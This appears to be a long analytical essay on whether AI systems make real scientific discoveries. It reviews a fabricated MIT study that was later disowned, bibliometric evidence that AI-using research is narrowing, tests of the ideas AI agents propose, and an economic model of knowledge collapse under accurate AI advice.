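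OpenAI and Molecule.one used a similar approach to improve a reaction that drug chemists rely on but struggle to run consistently. R&D World reports that they combined OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 with Molecule.one's chemistry agent, Maria, and an automated laboratory, which tested the reaction in tiny volumes of liquid. Chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand on a larger scale and confirmed the results.

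This is a stronger check than the one behind A-Lab's correction, which reanalysed the original X-ray data without repeating the experiments. The contribution is also easier to define, because the claim is that a known reaction now works better. But it is an advance in chemical methods, so it does not show that AI can find new materials.

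## A disowned study and a bibliometric one: does science that uses AI find more?

AI systems have produced proofs, proteins and crystals, but these examples don't establish whether science as a whole discovers more by using AI. The most direct test would be to give an AI tool to randomly chosen scientists and compare their discoveries with those of colleagues who have to wait for it. In late 2024, a doctoral student at MIT appeared to have found a company that had run such a test.

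### The study that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described a large US company that gave an AI tool to the 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. The scientists specified the properties they wanted, and the tool suggested recipes for materials. The company had supposedly randomised the roll-out, so any difference in results could be attributed to the tool.

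In the reported results, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and a 17% rise in product innovation. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little because they wasted time testing poor suggestions.

Two leading MIT economists praised the paper. BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* quotes Daron Acemoglu, who later co-wrote the model of knowledge collapse, as calling it "fantastic", and David Autor as saying "I was floored". The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

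In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts. He thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date, and he wondered why a company would keep quiet about such a valuable invention. The two economists took their concerns to MIT, which investigated. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings.

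A Wall Street Journal investigation that November concluded that Toner-Rodgers had apparently invented the whole study (Dugan and Lahart, in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*). Elkan knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and both denied running the experiment or sharing data. Basic facts also differed between two drafts. The April 2024 draft listed 421 teams of scientists, and the draft from five months later listed 221. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. He did not respond to the newspaper.

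MIT asked the preprint server that hosts the paper to mark it as withdrawn. In December 2025 the economics catalogue EconPapers still listed Toner-Rodgers's abstract with no warning, so new readers could easily take the figures as genuine.

The experiment described in the paper probably never happened, so neither the paper nor its collapse is evidence about whether AI tools help scientists make discoveries. The paper also gives no support to its plausible claim that AI mostly helps the best scientists, which people may remember after they have forgotten its source.

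Surveys are a weaker substitute. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in *AI in Science*, a project led by Google. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If laboratories cannot test the ideas they already have fast enough, more ideas will not bring a matching rise in discoveries.

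### How Hao and colleagues compared 41 million papers

Publication records cover far more scientists than any survey. The largest study of this kind is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in Nature in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

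To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise them from titles and abstracts. They began with papers from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples, used the resulting model to find more AI-focused publications, and trained it again on those. Experts then labelled a sample of papers by hand, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels, on a scale where 1 means finding every AI paper and flagging no others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

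Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantages in output and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but those who used AI may still have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for.

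To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. They were also more concentrated by a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers are spread.

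Hao and colleagues conclude that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics that science studies, but their comparison doesn't support this conclusion. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't reduce the overall range. That range shrinks only if AI draws scientists away from more varied work they would otherwise have done.

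Some of the gap may also come from how the groups were formed. Papers that share any method, such as gene sequencing, will probably resemble one another more than papers chosen at random, if only because their abstracts use the same technical terms. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another method would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

### Whether AI causes the narrowing

Hao and colleagues looked for reasons why scientists use AI on some topics more than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference, but the amount of available data mattered a great deal. AI may lead scientists to choose questions with plenty of data over those with little, such as how natural phenomena first arose. Alternatively, scientists who already worked with large datasets may have been the first to find AI useful, in which case AI changed their methods but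 not their subjects. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

AlphaFold allows a better test, because its predictions reached biologists almost overnight. Hill and Stein found that basic research then moved towards less-studied proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, which draws on 245,396 measured protein structures, similarly reports that biologists had long been studying fewer and fewer new proteins, but that the decline stopped after AlphaFold's release. Mohnen and Gans found no rise in structures of previously unsolved proteins, so the effect on laboratory measurements is still in dispute. But AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, and in this case AI does not seem to have confined scientists to the topics they already knew best.

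Most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study are also too old to show much about today's AI. The methods Hao's team found most often include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which summarises data with fewer variables, but neither method generates hypotheses. The data end in March 2025 and exclude mathematics, so they cover none of the proofs from 2026.

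Researchers disagree about how much science has changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) analyzed 39 million papers and found that the range of ideas narrowed after the release and that papers became much less likely to claim that something has no effect. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers and found little change. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics, measured by how much the vocabulary of two papers overlaps, stayed flat from 2015 to 2025.

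Anyone who attributes a narrowing of science to language models has to rule out older trends and changes in format, as two other results from Bekkerman and colleagues show. Computer science did become narrower, but it had been narrowing almost steadily since 2015. Biomedical papers seemed to converge faster after 2022, but largely because journals had standardised their statements on matters such as licensing and authors' roles. Once the team removed 105 stock terms, most of the decline in variety disappeared.

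Grant applications show what scientists plan to study before they publish results. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Yifan Qian and colleagues at Northwestern University. They estimated from word choice how much of each abstract AI had written or edited, then measured how closely the proposal resembled projects that the same US agency had funded the year before. Proposals with more signs of AI resembled those projects more closely. At the National Institutes of Health, they were also more likely to win funding and led to modestly more papers, mostly routine ones.

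This could mean that AI steers scientists towards safe ideas, or that scientists with safe ideas use AI more. AI editing might also replace unusual wording with standard phrases, making an original project look conventional to the software comparing abstracts. But if reviewers reward the result, other applicants have a reason to copy it.

Some evidence points the other way. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared authors' citations before and after they began using language models, with non-users as a control group, and found that users began citing more diverse work. AI can therefore broaden scientists' reading even if it also narrows the range of ideas they propose.

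### Which problems AI agents propose

The ideas AI agents propose also seem less varied than the papers they cite. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared the ideas and citations of AI agents with those of human research communities. For five of the six models tested, the agents trailed people by more in the variety of their ideas than in the variety of their citations. A group of agents could draw on as much literature as a human community and still keep proposing similar ideas.

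The largest test of agents' ideas found a similar pattern. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five language models and five ways of organising their work, one of which followed the design of Google's co-scientist. Each attempt began with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new. The AI ideas were less varied than human papers, with an average distance between ideas in the same area that was 7.5% smaller. This was true in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception.

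The ideas differed from earlier work mainly in method. About 90% included a method not found in the five starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question. This fits the cases in mathematics, where the AI systems found new arguments for problems people had already posed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, though, because giving them five papers on one topic encourages them to stay close to it.

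The two studies differ on whether better models explore more widely. Four of Tang and Yang's five models were small. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, came closer to topics that attract many citations but covered a narrower range than the small ones, about 11% narrower than the matching human papers. In Evans's study, 6,749 scientists judged AI ideas based on their own papers. Models that reason step by step before answering explored a wider range than models that do not, although none of them proposed on its own that an effect might not exist. Neither study tested the systems behind the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

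*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives two reasons to expect narrow choices. Agents tend to favour problems where success is easy to measure, and training models to give answers people prefer makes those answers less varied. Scale alone would not fix either problem. The first reason resembles Hao and colleagues' finding about data, since both concern problems that are convenient to work on.

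People can counteract some of this through their instructions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent choose its own questions. Its choices shifted considerably when Fujimura reworded the one- or two-sentence description of the research area. The result comes from only 13 trial runs, but it suggests that agents given different starting points would choose more varied questions than agents given the same one.

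In practice, AI also influences people. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that those exploring new directions often ask ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. If thousands of scientists receive similar suggestions, research could narrow as Peterson feared public knowledge would, even if every suggestion is good.

### Counting papers and examining discoveries

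Researchers can detect that kind of narrowing only by studying many discoveries together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new beside the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. Each would pass a novelty test, because the test compares an idea with past work and not with the other 999. Aggregate studies can also include projects that nobody announced and, with a suitable control group, estimate what scientists would have done without AI.

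But paper and citation counts don't measure whether a result is correct. A chemist who cites GNoME to criticise its list of crystals adds as much to its citation count as one who uses the list to make a new compound. Averages also hide rare successes. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture changed what specialists believed about an 80-year-old problem, but as one paper among millions, it would have no visible effect on the average. Only a close reading of the proof and of the record of how the model found it could establish that the result was right and how much of it came from AI.

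An experiment could combine the two approaches. A funder could give a research agent to laboratories chosen at random and make the others wait a year. Specialists who did not know which laboratories had the agent would judge whether each result was correct and new. The funder would also have to publish the data and name the laboratories, so that outsiders could confirm that the experiment took place.

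## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Until someone runs an experiment like that, individual cases remain the best evidence of what AI can discover. The table compares the main cases on the four questions and divides the work into stages: problem, idea, testing (proof, in mathematics) and independent checking.

| Case | Correct? | New? | People's share | AI's share | Can others understand and use it? |
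|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's yeast genes | Mostly, one doubtful | 12 of 20 hypotheses | Problem, checking | Idea, testing | Yes |
| Unit distance conjecture | Yes | Yes, earlier ideas uncredited | Problem, checking | Idea, proof | Yes, within days |
| Jacobian conjecture | Yes | Yes | Problem, perhaps hints, checking | Idea | Yes, within a week |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Checking; choice of problem not stated | Idea, proof | In theory, no practical use yet |
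| Navier–Stokes with a force | Yes | Yes, by a route people had opened | Problem, managing the agents | Idea, proof, Lean code | Yes, after mathematicians simplified it |
| Yang–Mills existence | Yes | Yes, earlier work uncredited | Problem, deciding what to prove, checking | Idea, proof | Unclear so far |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Problem, part of the idea, checking | Part of the idea, Lean proof | As a theorem, but not its methods |
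| OpenAI's 372 results | Mostly, as far as anyone has checked | Mostly unexamined | Problem, some checking | Idea, proof | Varies |
| Spread of cf-PICIs | Yes | No, the Imperial team had it | Problem, testing | Idea | Yes |
| ART repeats | The pattern is real, its function unknown | Disputed | Where to look, laboratory work | Noticing the pattern | As a starting point |
| AlphaFold's structures | Mostly, with a reliability score | Yes | Problem, method, testing | Predictions | Yes, widely |
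| Claude's protein binders | 354 of 1,320 bound | Yes | Problem, testing | Designs | The data, yes; no known function |
| GNoME's crystals | Some; others have made 736 | Disputed | Problem, testing | Candidates, energy estimates | As a list of leads |
| A-Lab's compounds | 36 of 57 by its team's count, disputed | None shown to be | Problem, checking | Recipes, testing | Mainly the failures |
| MatterGen's compound | Property within 20% of prediction | Only in its proportions | Problem, testing | Design | Little so far |

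In every case, AI supplied at least part of the idea. People chose the problem or the area to search in every case where the record shows who chose. In mathematics, the results hold up and the disputes are mostly about credit, while in materials science, critics question both what the systems made and whether it was new.

Someone thought each of these cases worth announcing, so we can't use the table to estimate how often AI succeeds. It can still refute a claim that AI never does something.

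### Does AI only recombine what people know?

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong claim that AI tells experts nothing new. The unit distance proof is a good one, because the model found an idea that surprised the specialists who checked it. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is another. Even before the autumn's results, the philosopher Petr Jedlička concluded in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that AI's work in mathematics and science had refuted the strongest versions of the claim, though it had not settled whether AI systems understand what they produce.

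Human mathematicians are credited with discoveries even though every theorem they prove is already implicit in accepted axioms. A defender of the strong claim would therefore need another reason to discount the unit distance proof besides its being implicit in known mathematics.

The weak claim, that AI builds new results from known parts, is almost impossible to refute, because a result can be divided until its parts are familiar. A proof is a series of permitted steps, and nearly all natural proteins are chains of the same 20 amino acids. The claim applies to both the unit distance proof and MatterGen's compound, so it doesn't help us judge how much either is worth.

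The idea that new ideas come from combining old ones also fits human research. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on it in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). A stock of 100 ideas has 4,950 possible pairs, and a stock of 200 has 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. Weitzman concluded that a society is unlikely to run out of combinations and is limited instead by its capacity to turn promising ones into something usable.

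If Weitzman is right, AI could discover a great deal even if it only recombined existing ideas. Language models can propose combinations very easily, which makes it more important to be able to tell the few good ones from the rest.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. A second model trained on all those attempts would learn mostly mistakes. But 5,000 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of including a correct answer, and a perfect verifier would pick it out. Singling out one answer from a thousand takes about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions (2¹⁰ is 1,024). That information comes from the verifier and need not be in the training data.

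Jedlička describes a simple system of this kind, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. A language model wrote candidate solutions, and an evaluator filtered out errors and fabrications. The system found new solutions to the cap-set problem, which is to determine how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line.

A laboratory test measures something about the world that reasoning from the training text alone could not guarantee, whereas a proof checker only checks whether a proof follows the rules of logic. A checked proof can still add to what people know, because they can know all the axioms without knowing what follows from them.

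A verifier can also help during training, before anyone poses the problem. Developers train models on questions with checkable answers and reward the attempts that pass. This may be part of why OpenAI's model could produce the unit distance proof in one go.

Verifier errors do the most damage when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the verifier wrongly passes 1% of bad answers, a thousand attempts will yield about ten wrong answers along with the right one. Only about one in 11 of the apparent discoveries is then real, and a longer search produces more false ones at the same rate.

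The differences between fields largely follow from how quickly and directly results can be checked. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a proof assistant accepts a proof or reports the error within seconds. A DFT calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a crystal is stable. Making the crystal can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. At ten seconds per check, a computer could test about 260,000 short proofs in the month that one synthesis might take.

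Materials science combines a very large search with a fallible screen. The X-ray analysis that should catch the screen's mistakes can miss disorder, as the screen can.

Some results in biology can be checked much faster than others. A sensor can show within weeks whether a protein binds, which is partly why Claude's designs are such clear evidence. Finding out whether a protein is useful in a patient takes years.

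Mathematics may also suit AI systems because mathematicians write down most of what is needed to check their work, and because it needs no equipment, so AI companies can try thousands of problems at once. The cases don't fully show how much of the success in mathematics came from these advantages and how much from having Lean. But Claude's success with proteins suggests that a fast, reliable test helps outside mathematics too.

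Like Lean, a laboratory test can't show that a result is new, since a drug's effect on cells doesn't depend on whether someone has tried it before. Jedlička reports that the chemist Derek Lowe objected to the co-scientist's work on leukaemia because researchers had already investigated a pathway that it presented as a new target.

### The case against AI scientists

*Agentic AI Scientists*, published in May 2026, argues that AI agents make useful assistants but are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. It explicitly exempts mathematics, because fast verifiers can make up for several of the weaknesses it describes. The proofs of autumn 2026 are therefore what one would expect if its argument is right, and they cannot refute it.

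Its objection about problem selection is the best supported. An AI system can search for a solid battery material that conducts ions well, but someone first has to decide that conductivity is the bottleneck, rather than stability or manufacturing. People made that kind of decision in nearly every case in the table. Anthropic's agents came closest to an exception when one of them pursued an odd repeat that nobody had asked about, but people had already chosen the enzyme family. Even *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026), a review that predicts increasingly autonomous machine scientists, keeps people central to framing problems.

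A related objection is that papers leave out practical skills, such as recognising a measurement that looks too clean, and rarely report failed experiments. A model trained on papers may therefore recommend materials that several laboratories have given up on. *Agentic AI Scientists* cites a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failures. The model did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds.

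That study supports the objection, but it also suggests that laboratories could help by recording and sharing their failures. Anthropic's protein experiment doesn't count against the objection, because its prompt included pages of specialist guidance. The gap matters less in mathematics, where an agent can retry a failed approach and find out for itself why it fails.

The third objection is that training models to give answers people prefer makes those answers less varied. In an experiment offered in support, researchers gave 12 leading models from four companies the text of 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the most similar. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models scored 0.64, almost as high as repeated answers from the same model (0.72). Ten hypotheses from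 one model amounted to 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

This finding is a reason not to assume that a second model will give an independent opinion. It doesn't show that AI systems' answers vary less than people's, because the study compared models only with each other. Ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might also give similar answers.

The paper also says that a model trained on the literature is unlikely to propose ideas that contradict it. Its example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible and won a Nobel Prize for it 29 years later. The paper argues that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern.

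The mathematical results answer part of this objection. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which most experts believed, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers relied on. A model may only rarely propose an idea that goes against the consensus, but if ideas can be checked quickly, it is possible to test enough of them to find the rare ones that do. A chemist who can test only five suggestions is much less likely to find one, because all five may be conventional.

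The objection also remains strong for experiments that give unexpected results. *Agentic AI Scientists* cites a study by Ríos-García and colleagues that covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it in only 26%. Better tools and instructions probably won't fix this, because differences between the underlying models explained far more of the variation in success. One agent's success in noticing repeats in viral DNA doesn't outweigh these results, although newer models may do better.

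The paper argues that most tests of scientific AI measure the wrong thing. In one example, models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without being shown the X-rays. The mathematical discoveries avoid this problem. Nobody had an answer key for the unit distance conjecture, so the model could not have solved it by exploiting patterns in the questions. But solving an open problem with a clear goal is different from running an investigation in which each result changes what to ask next.

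### New problems, concepts and theories

Jedlička raises a different doubt, arguing that no AI discovery has changed how a whole field thinks and that AI's greatest successes have been answers to specific questions within existing frameworks.

The mathematical results of the following months were much larger than those Jedlička reviewed, but they fit this description too. People had posed the Riemann hypothesis long before, and the proof confirmed what most number theorists believed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest to an exception because it removed an assumption on which researchers had built a large theory, but people proposed the assumption that might replace it. In the Yang–Mills case, people also worked out which theorem would show that the AI had constructed the right theory.

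Few human scientists ever change how a field thinks, so failing to do so is no reason to deny that AI makes discoveries. That failure concerns a particular kind of discovery, such as posing a fruitful problem, inventing a concept or building a theory.

An old program called BACON shows how finding a law differs from inventing a concept. As King explains, it rediscovered well-known laws by searching numerical data for constant ratios and products. Kepler's third law is a regularity of this type. The square of a planet's year, measured in Earth years, equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of Earth's distance. For Jupiter, 11.86² and 5.2³ are both about 141. A program given the two columns of numbers can find this relation by trial and error, but the columns don't contain the concept Newton used to explain it, a force between all masses.

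King thinks that getting a machine to invent concepts its designers did not specify is an unsolved problem. The programs AM and EURISKO were early attempts at this in the 1970s and 1980s.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues tested something close to Newton's step. Zhang Jiaxin reports in Science and Technology Daily that they gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the motion, but instead of finding the single law behind it, it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. The model was built for orbital mechanics, so its failure is weak evidence about research agents, which can write down an equation and test it on every system.

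Mullainathan called the unit distance proof a real conceptual advance. He thought the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force, although it still combined ideas already in the literature. Conceptual novelty is therefore a matter of degree, and AI has achieved a small degree of it.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind is more pessimistic. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many examples, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had too little data to reach those assumptions by induction, and nobody can deduce a starting assumption, so he needed abduction. Zahavy concludes that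 language models are "structurally incapable" of this step and suggests that AI would need a simulated physical world to reason about.

The history is better evidence for the distinction than for calling AI systems "incapable". An AI system that guesses an unexpected construction and then proves that it works is doing something similar to abduction. The main difference is that a mathematician judges the guess by fixed rules, whereas Einstein had to replace some of the rules. Experiments are needed to find out whether systems that can make and prove such guesses under fixed rules can also replace the rules.

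### Models that know only the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that success "would be AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he wants AI to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just prove someone else's.

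The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. By 1907 Einstein had published the idea that, within a small region, nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used it to calculate how gravity bends light. A model trained up to 1911 could read about much of the leap that Zahavy considers out of reach, and would mainly have to find the mathematics to complete it. A 1906 cut-off would better test the leap itself.

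*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 does not reliably work. Researchers therefore have to train new models only on old text, and several teams have begun to do so.

The most direct attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Hla gave it descriptions of observations that had puzzled physicists, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea further, and it usually failed, imitating the language of old physics without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related. Hla had also given it Einstein's thought experiment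 about a person in a lift, which is a large hint towards general relativity.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, another model with a cut-off close to the one Hassabis suggested. It has 7.24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text. Its makers wrote a test based on 2,344 events to check what the model's knowledge covers and whether it stops at the cut-off. A rediscovery by the model can't be trusted unless the cut-off holds.

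Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. *Introducing talkie* (2026), by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. If a model like this produced a theory from after its cutoff date, sceptics could reasonably suspect that the theory had leaked into its training data.

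Old text is also scarce and badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The systems that produced the proofs of 2026 are far more capable, so a historical model's failure is weak evidence of what today's methods could do with enough old text.

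Talkie has had one small success with something it could not have read about, since digital computers did not exist in 1930. After seeing a few examples in the programming language Python, it sometimes wrote correct programs. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forwards, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

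*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids the shortage of old text by rewriting known breakthroughs as puzzles without the field's technical terms and asking current models to solve them. It can therefore test much stronger models, but a model might still recognise the breakthrough.

Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before 2012 and see whether it proposes turning CRISPR into a gene-editing tool, as scientists did that year. Far more text survives from before 2012 than from before 1911, so the model could be stronger. The test would involve a smaller conceptual leap than general relativity, and researchers would still have to remove every later document from the training data. But a failure would be more informative than with the 1911 cut-off, because a lack of training data would be a less likely explanation.

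## How AI discovery changes the risk of knowledge collapse

AI systems have added to shared knowledge in several fields, so the assumption that they add nothing is false. Knowledge could still collapse because the same systems give people less reason to learn. The economic model of Acemoglu and colleagues helps compare the two effects because its equations put human learning and AI discovery in the same units.

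### The model without AI discoveries

Each person in the model estimates one general fact and one fact about their own case. An estimate is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. Knowing the personal fact is worthless without knowing the general one.

The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the community's estimate of the general fact. The chance of a correct general judgement is 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. At X = 0 the chance is zero, and at X = 1 it is about 68%.

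People choose how much effort, e, to put into learning about their own case. An AI system also advises them on that case, with accuracy τA. The more accurate the advice, the less their own effort improves the result, so they put in less. Greater general knowledge leads them to put in more, because it makes facts about their own case more useful.

The same effort also produces some general knowledge, at a rate λ. The community pools what its members learn, on a scale I, which adds λ·I·e to the stock. Then the world changes, and this drift adds a variance of Σ² to the community's estimate. The next period's stock follows from

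1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ·I·e) + Σ²

Suppose Σ² is 1 and X is 0.5. If people add another 0.5, the stock reaches 1 and drift brings it back to 0.5, so the learning only offsets the drift. Even perfect knowledge would fall to 1/Σ² by the next period, so 1/Σ² is the ceiling on the stock.

### Why the trap needs an elasticity above 4

A community with no general knowledge stays that way, because nobody gains by learning. Whether a community with almost none loses the rest depends on how fast two things shrink as general knowledge, X, falls.

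When X is small, drift removes about Σ²X² in each period, so halving X cuts the loss to a quarter. The reward for effort is then roughly proportional to √X. Effort elasticity (ε) is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward falls by 1%, so effort is roughly proportional to X^(ε/2).

With an elasticity of 2, halving X halves people's effort. Effort then shrinks more slowly than the loss from drift, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, halving X cuts effort to an eighth. People no longer replace the knowledge that drift removes, so it keeps declining. Effort and loss shrink at the same rate when the elasticity ε is exactly 4.

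Below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive level. More accurate advice lowers that level but doesn't trap the community at zero. Above 4, a community can get stuck at zero even without AI. A community that pools enough knowledge can also settle at a high level, with a tipping point between the two outcomes.

More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point and lowers the high level until, at some accuracy, the two meet. Above that accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge falls to zero no matter how much the community started with. Because the high level disappears while it is still well above zero, a small improvement in AI advice can cause a large long-run loss of knowledge.

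Better pooling raises this threshold, but slowly. In very large communities, the threshold grows with the logarithm of the pooling scale I, so tolerating advice that is twice as accurate requires roughly squaring I.

An elasticity above 4 would be a strong reaction, since people would cut their effort by more than a third if the reward for learning fell by 10%. The condition is harder to meet if people can learn about their own case partly separately from general matters. When Acemoglu and colleagues let general knowledge grow with e^β instead of e, the critical elasticity becomes 4/β. If β is a half, the trap requires an elasticity above 8.

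They also consider an AI system that helps people pool their knowledge. If pooling improves too slowly as advice becomes more accurate, very accurate advice still drives general knowledge towards zero.

### Deliberately blurred advice

In the model, moderately accurate advice can make people better off, while very accurate advice makes them worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a regulator who adds random errors to AI recommendations. If knowledge has fallen too far, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so people have to learn for themselves. Once knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, the regulator allows advice again but permanently caps its accuracy. This works only if the community still knows enough to recover without AI.

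The cap would be hard to set. For a very large community, the paper's formulas put the best accuracy at ε/(ε + 1) times the level that makes collapse certain, where ε is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 5, the best accuracy is 83% of that level, so a cap set 20% too high would reach it. The right cap depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

Kallel and El Louadi doubt that the policy is politically feasible. No company wants to make its product worse, and one that did so alone would lose customers to competitors. Governments would also have to define accuracy and check it across borders. Kallel and El Louadi see more hope in rules for particular professions and in warnings like those on medicines.

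They prefer to strengthen the institutions that pool human knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories. Acemoglu and colleagues' model supports this, because better pooling raises welfare whenever the high-knowledge outcome exists. A country could also fund these institutions without waiting for an international agreement.

A cap on AI accuracy would have to limit advice without limiting research. These are separate quantities in the equations, but the same AI model can recommend a treatment to a patient and search for a new one. A rule that made the model less accurate at both would also reduce what AI adds to general knowledge.

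### Adding AI discoveries

To include discovery, Acemoglu and colleagues add a term τ for the general knowledge that AI contributes in each period:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ·I·e + τ) + Σ²

When AI discovery adds to general knowledge, it can no longer settle at zero, though the level of knowledge can still get stuck low. Having a little general knowledge available also gives people a reason to make some effort.

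If τ stays the same, more accurate advice still reduces the stock of knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for both the highest and the lowest level at which knowledge can settle (Proposition 15).

The paper gives no numerical example, so the following figures are a new illustration. If Σ² is 1 and people make no effort, the stock settles where X² + τX − τ = 0, which gives X = (−τ + √(τ² + 4τ))/2.

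| AI discovery per period (τ) | Stock of general knowledge (X) | Chance of a correct general judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 66% |
| Ceiling | 1 | 68% |

These figures are minimums for each rate of discovery, because people in the extended model always make some effort. Even a small inflow makes a large difference when the alternative is zero. Further increases help less, because discovery cannot raise the stock above the ceiling that drift sets. In a world that changed faster, with Σ² = 4, the ceiling would be 0.25, and even unlimited discovery would leave general judgements right only 38% of the time.

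In this equation, the level at which the stock of general knowledge settles depends only on the total inflow, λ·I·e + τ. AI therefore raises that level if it adds more to the inflow than it removes by displacing human learning, and lowers it if it adds less.

Suppose people add 1 per period before they have AI, which keeps X at 0.62. AI advice then cuts their contribution to 0.1. If AI discovery adds 0.5, the total is 0.6 and X falls to 0.53. If discovery adds 2, X rises to 0.74.

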